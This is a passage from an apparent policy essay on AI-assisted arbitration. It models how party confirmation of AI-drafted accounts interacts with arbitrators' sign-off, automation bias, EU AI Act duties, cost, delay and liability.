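Green's objection, like the warning about "human-washing", also applies to party confirmation. The owner in the roofing dispute would find it harder to complain about a misplaced photograph after confirming the evidence map.

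The EU's AI Act takes the approach Green criticises, but it is more specific than most such rules. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of writing this psychological concept into law.

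The physicians with 20 hours of training showed that awareness is a low standard. Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, and it doesn't require anyone to ask the affected person whether the system has interpreted the case correctly.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts, and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution. A recital limits the latter to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, such as a binding award. However, the Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task. A tool that only wrote accounts for parties to confirm might qualify, while one that also drafted the award probably would not. If the first tool were exempt, the legal duty of oversight would not cover the step at which a misfiled photograph enters the case.

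None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including dispute resolution, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Comparing the errors that remain

A simple model shows when party confirmation improves on human sign-off and when it makes things worse. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI makes a serious error, and *h* the share of those errors that the human reviewer catches. With sign-off alone, the share of cases that end with an error is:

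**e(1 − h)**

Now add a checkpoint. Let *c* be the share of errors that the parties could see at that point, and *a* the share of visible errors that they report. The reviewer then catches a share *h′* of the errors that remain, after learning that the parties have confirmed the account. The share of cases that end with an error becomes:

**e(1 − ca)(1 − h′)**

The table uses invented inputs. It assumes that the AI makes a serious error in 10% of cases, the reviewer working alone catches 40% of errors, and the parties report 30% of the errors they could see.

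| Design | Errors visible to the parties (*c*) | Reviewer's catch rate | Cases that end with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off alone | Not applicable | 40% | 6.0% |
| Both, with an equally careful reviewer | All | 40% | 4.2% |
| Both, with an equally careful reviewer | Half | 40% | 5.1% |
| Both, with a reviewer lulled by the confirmation | All | 10% | 6.3% |
| Both, with a reviewer lulled by the confirmation | Half | 10% | 7.7% |

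Adding party confirmation reduces errors if the reviewer stays careful, but it increases them if the reviewer becomes too lax as a result. The two designs leave the same number of errors when the reviewer's catch rate after confirmation is *h′* = 1 − (1 − *h*)/(1 − *ca*). This break-even rate is higher when the parties catch fewer errors. It is about 14% if the parties can see every error and 29% if they can see half. It would be about 31% if they could see every error but caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the Claude Code testers refused.

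In the model, if *ca* is larger than *h*, the parties catch more errors than the reviewer would have caught alone, so adding the checkpoint reduces errors even if the reviewer stops checking altogether. Confirmation is therefore safe to add where sign-off catches almost no errors, as when a reviewer signs every 1.2 seconds, and riskiest where a conscientious reviewer might start to rely on it.

### Which errors each side catches

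A single catch rate combines errors the reviewer could find in the file with errors the file doesn't reveal. Suppose 100 cases contain ten errors. Five are obvious, and the reviewer catches four of them. The other five, like the returned boards in the roofing dispute, can't be detected from the file, so the reviewer catches none. *h* is then 40%, as before.

Suppose the parties catch three of the ten errors. If all three are obvious, the reviewer catches 80% of the two obvious errors left, and on average 5.4 errors remain. If all three are hidden, only 3.0 remain. The difference arises because the reviewer would have caught most of the three obvious errors anyway.

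In the first case the reviewer's catch rate on the remaining errors also falls to about 23%, although the reviewer is as careful as before. A service whose arbitrators caught fewer mistakes after it introduced a checkpoint could not assume that they had become less careful, because the parties might already have removed the easy mistakes.

The model also leaves out false corrections. When the reviewer is equally careful and all errors are visible, the checkpoint reduces errors by 1.8 percentage points. If self-serving false corrections spoiled 2% of the 90 sound accounts and the reviewer missed them all, they would add 1.8 points and cancel the gain. A service should therefore have someone check corrections at least as carefully as the original account.

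Some errors arise only after the checkpoint, such as the misread payment clause in the roofing example or the invented cases in Quebec. For these, *c* is zero and the reviewer has to catch them all. A service whose serious errors are mostly in the legal analysis would gain more from checking citations than from asking the parties to confirm the facts.

### What a confirmation does to the reviewer

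The comparison depends heavily on *h′*, and the experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives some idea of how far *h′* might fall. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer before they made their final choice. When their initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought at least one did.

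A supporting source, like a party's confirmation, is a sign that someone other than the AI vouches for the text. If confirmation reduced an arbitrator's catch rate by the same proportion, the rate would fall from 40% to about 15%, barely above the 14% break-even. If the parties could also see only half the errors, the checkpoint would do harm.

This comparison is rough. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been harder to reject anyway. Also, a source is evidence about the medical question, whereas two opponents may confirm an account only because neither read it closely. An experienced arbitrator might discount their confirmation for that reason.

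Researchers could measure *h* and *h′* by running the experiment suggested earlier, in which they tell only half the arbitrators about the confirmation. If each arbitrator reviewed one account with one error, about 32 arbitrators in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 10%. Detecting a fall to only 25% would take about 150 in each group. An institution with a large roster could run the 64-arbitrator version in a few weeks.

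Until someone has measured *h′*, a service could try to protect it by showing the arbitrator the parties' corrections but hiding who pressed "Confirm" until the arbitrator has finished checking. The arbitrator would still get all the useful information, since a correction points to a specific problem, but could not tell a confirmed entry from one that nobody had read.

### Cost, delay and who is answerable

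In the model's best case, the checkpoint prevents one error in about 56 cases. Suppose each side's lawyer spends two hours on the account at $300 an hour. That costs $1,200 a case, or about $67,000 for each error prevented, more than the roofing dispute is worth. If the roofer and the owner each spend 20 minutes reading the account themselves, and value their time at $50 an hour, the cost is about $1,900 per error prevented. These figures are invented too, but they suggest that small disputes need an account the parties can check without a lawyer.

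A service could instead spend the money on a better human review. To reach the same 4.2% without party confirmation, the reviewer would have to catch 58% of errors instead of 40%. With more time, the reviewer might reach that rate for errors such as a misfiled exhibit or an invented case, but would still not find out that the crew had sent ten boards back.

The two designs also divide the work differently. Reviewers are usually paid for their time, so the institution has to cover that expense or charge for it openly. At a checkpoint, the parties do the work, and it doesn't appear in the institution's accounts. An institution may therefore prefer to add a checkpoint rather than give its arbitrators more hours, even when the extra hours would prevent more errors.

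Sign-off alone is quicker unless the award is later annulled. In the Quebec case, the annulment came more than eight months after the award, and the parties then had to start again with a new arbitrator. If a checkpoint adds two weeks to each case, preventing one such annulment would offset the delay added to about 18 cases. Annulments are probably much rarer than one in 18 cases, and the checkpoint would not have prevented the Quebec annulment, so it has to be justified by more accurate awards rather than faster ones.

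Sign-off alone at least makes it clear who is answerable. The Quebec judge did not need to find out which AI tool had invented the cases, because the arbitrator had signed the award and had the duty to check it. But arbitrators are answerable only in a limited sense, since they usually can't be sued for their mistakes. In practice, the award loses its force and the parties pay for another hearing.

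Confirmation can make that responsibility less clear. If the owner's photograph stays under the wrong heading, the arbitrator can say that the owner confirmed the map. The owner can blame the AI, and the service can respond that the arbitrator made the final decision. A court might also treat the owner's failure to object as giving up the complaint, which would leave the owner worse off than under sign-off alone.

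The rules can prevent this by keeping the arbitrator responsible for the whole award, whatever the parties have confirmed. They could also require the arbitrator to state in the award which exhibits and authorities he or she opened. An arbitrator would find it harder to sign a false statement than to approve a draft unread, and a party challenging the award could check the statement against the platform's records.
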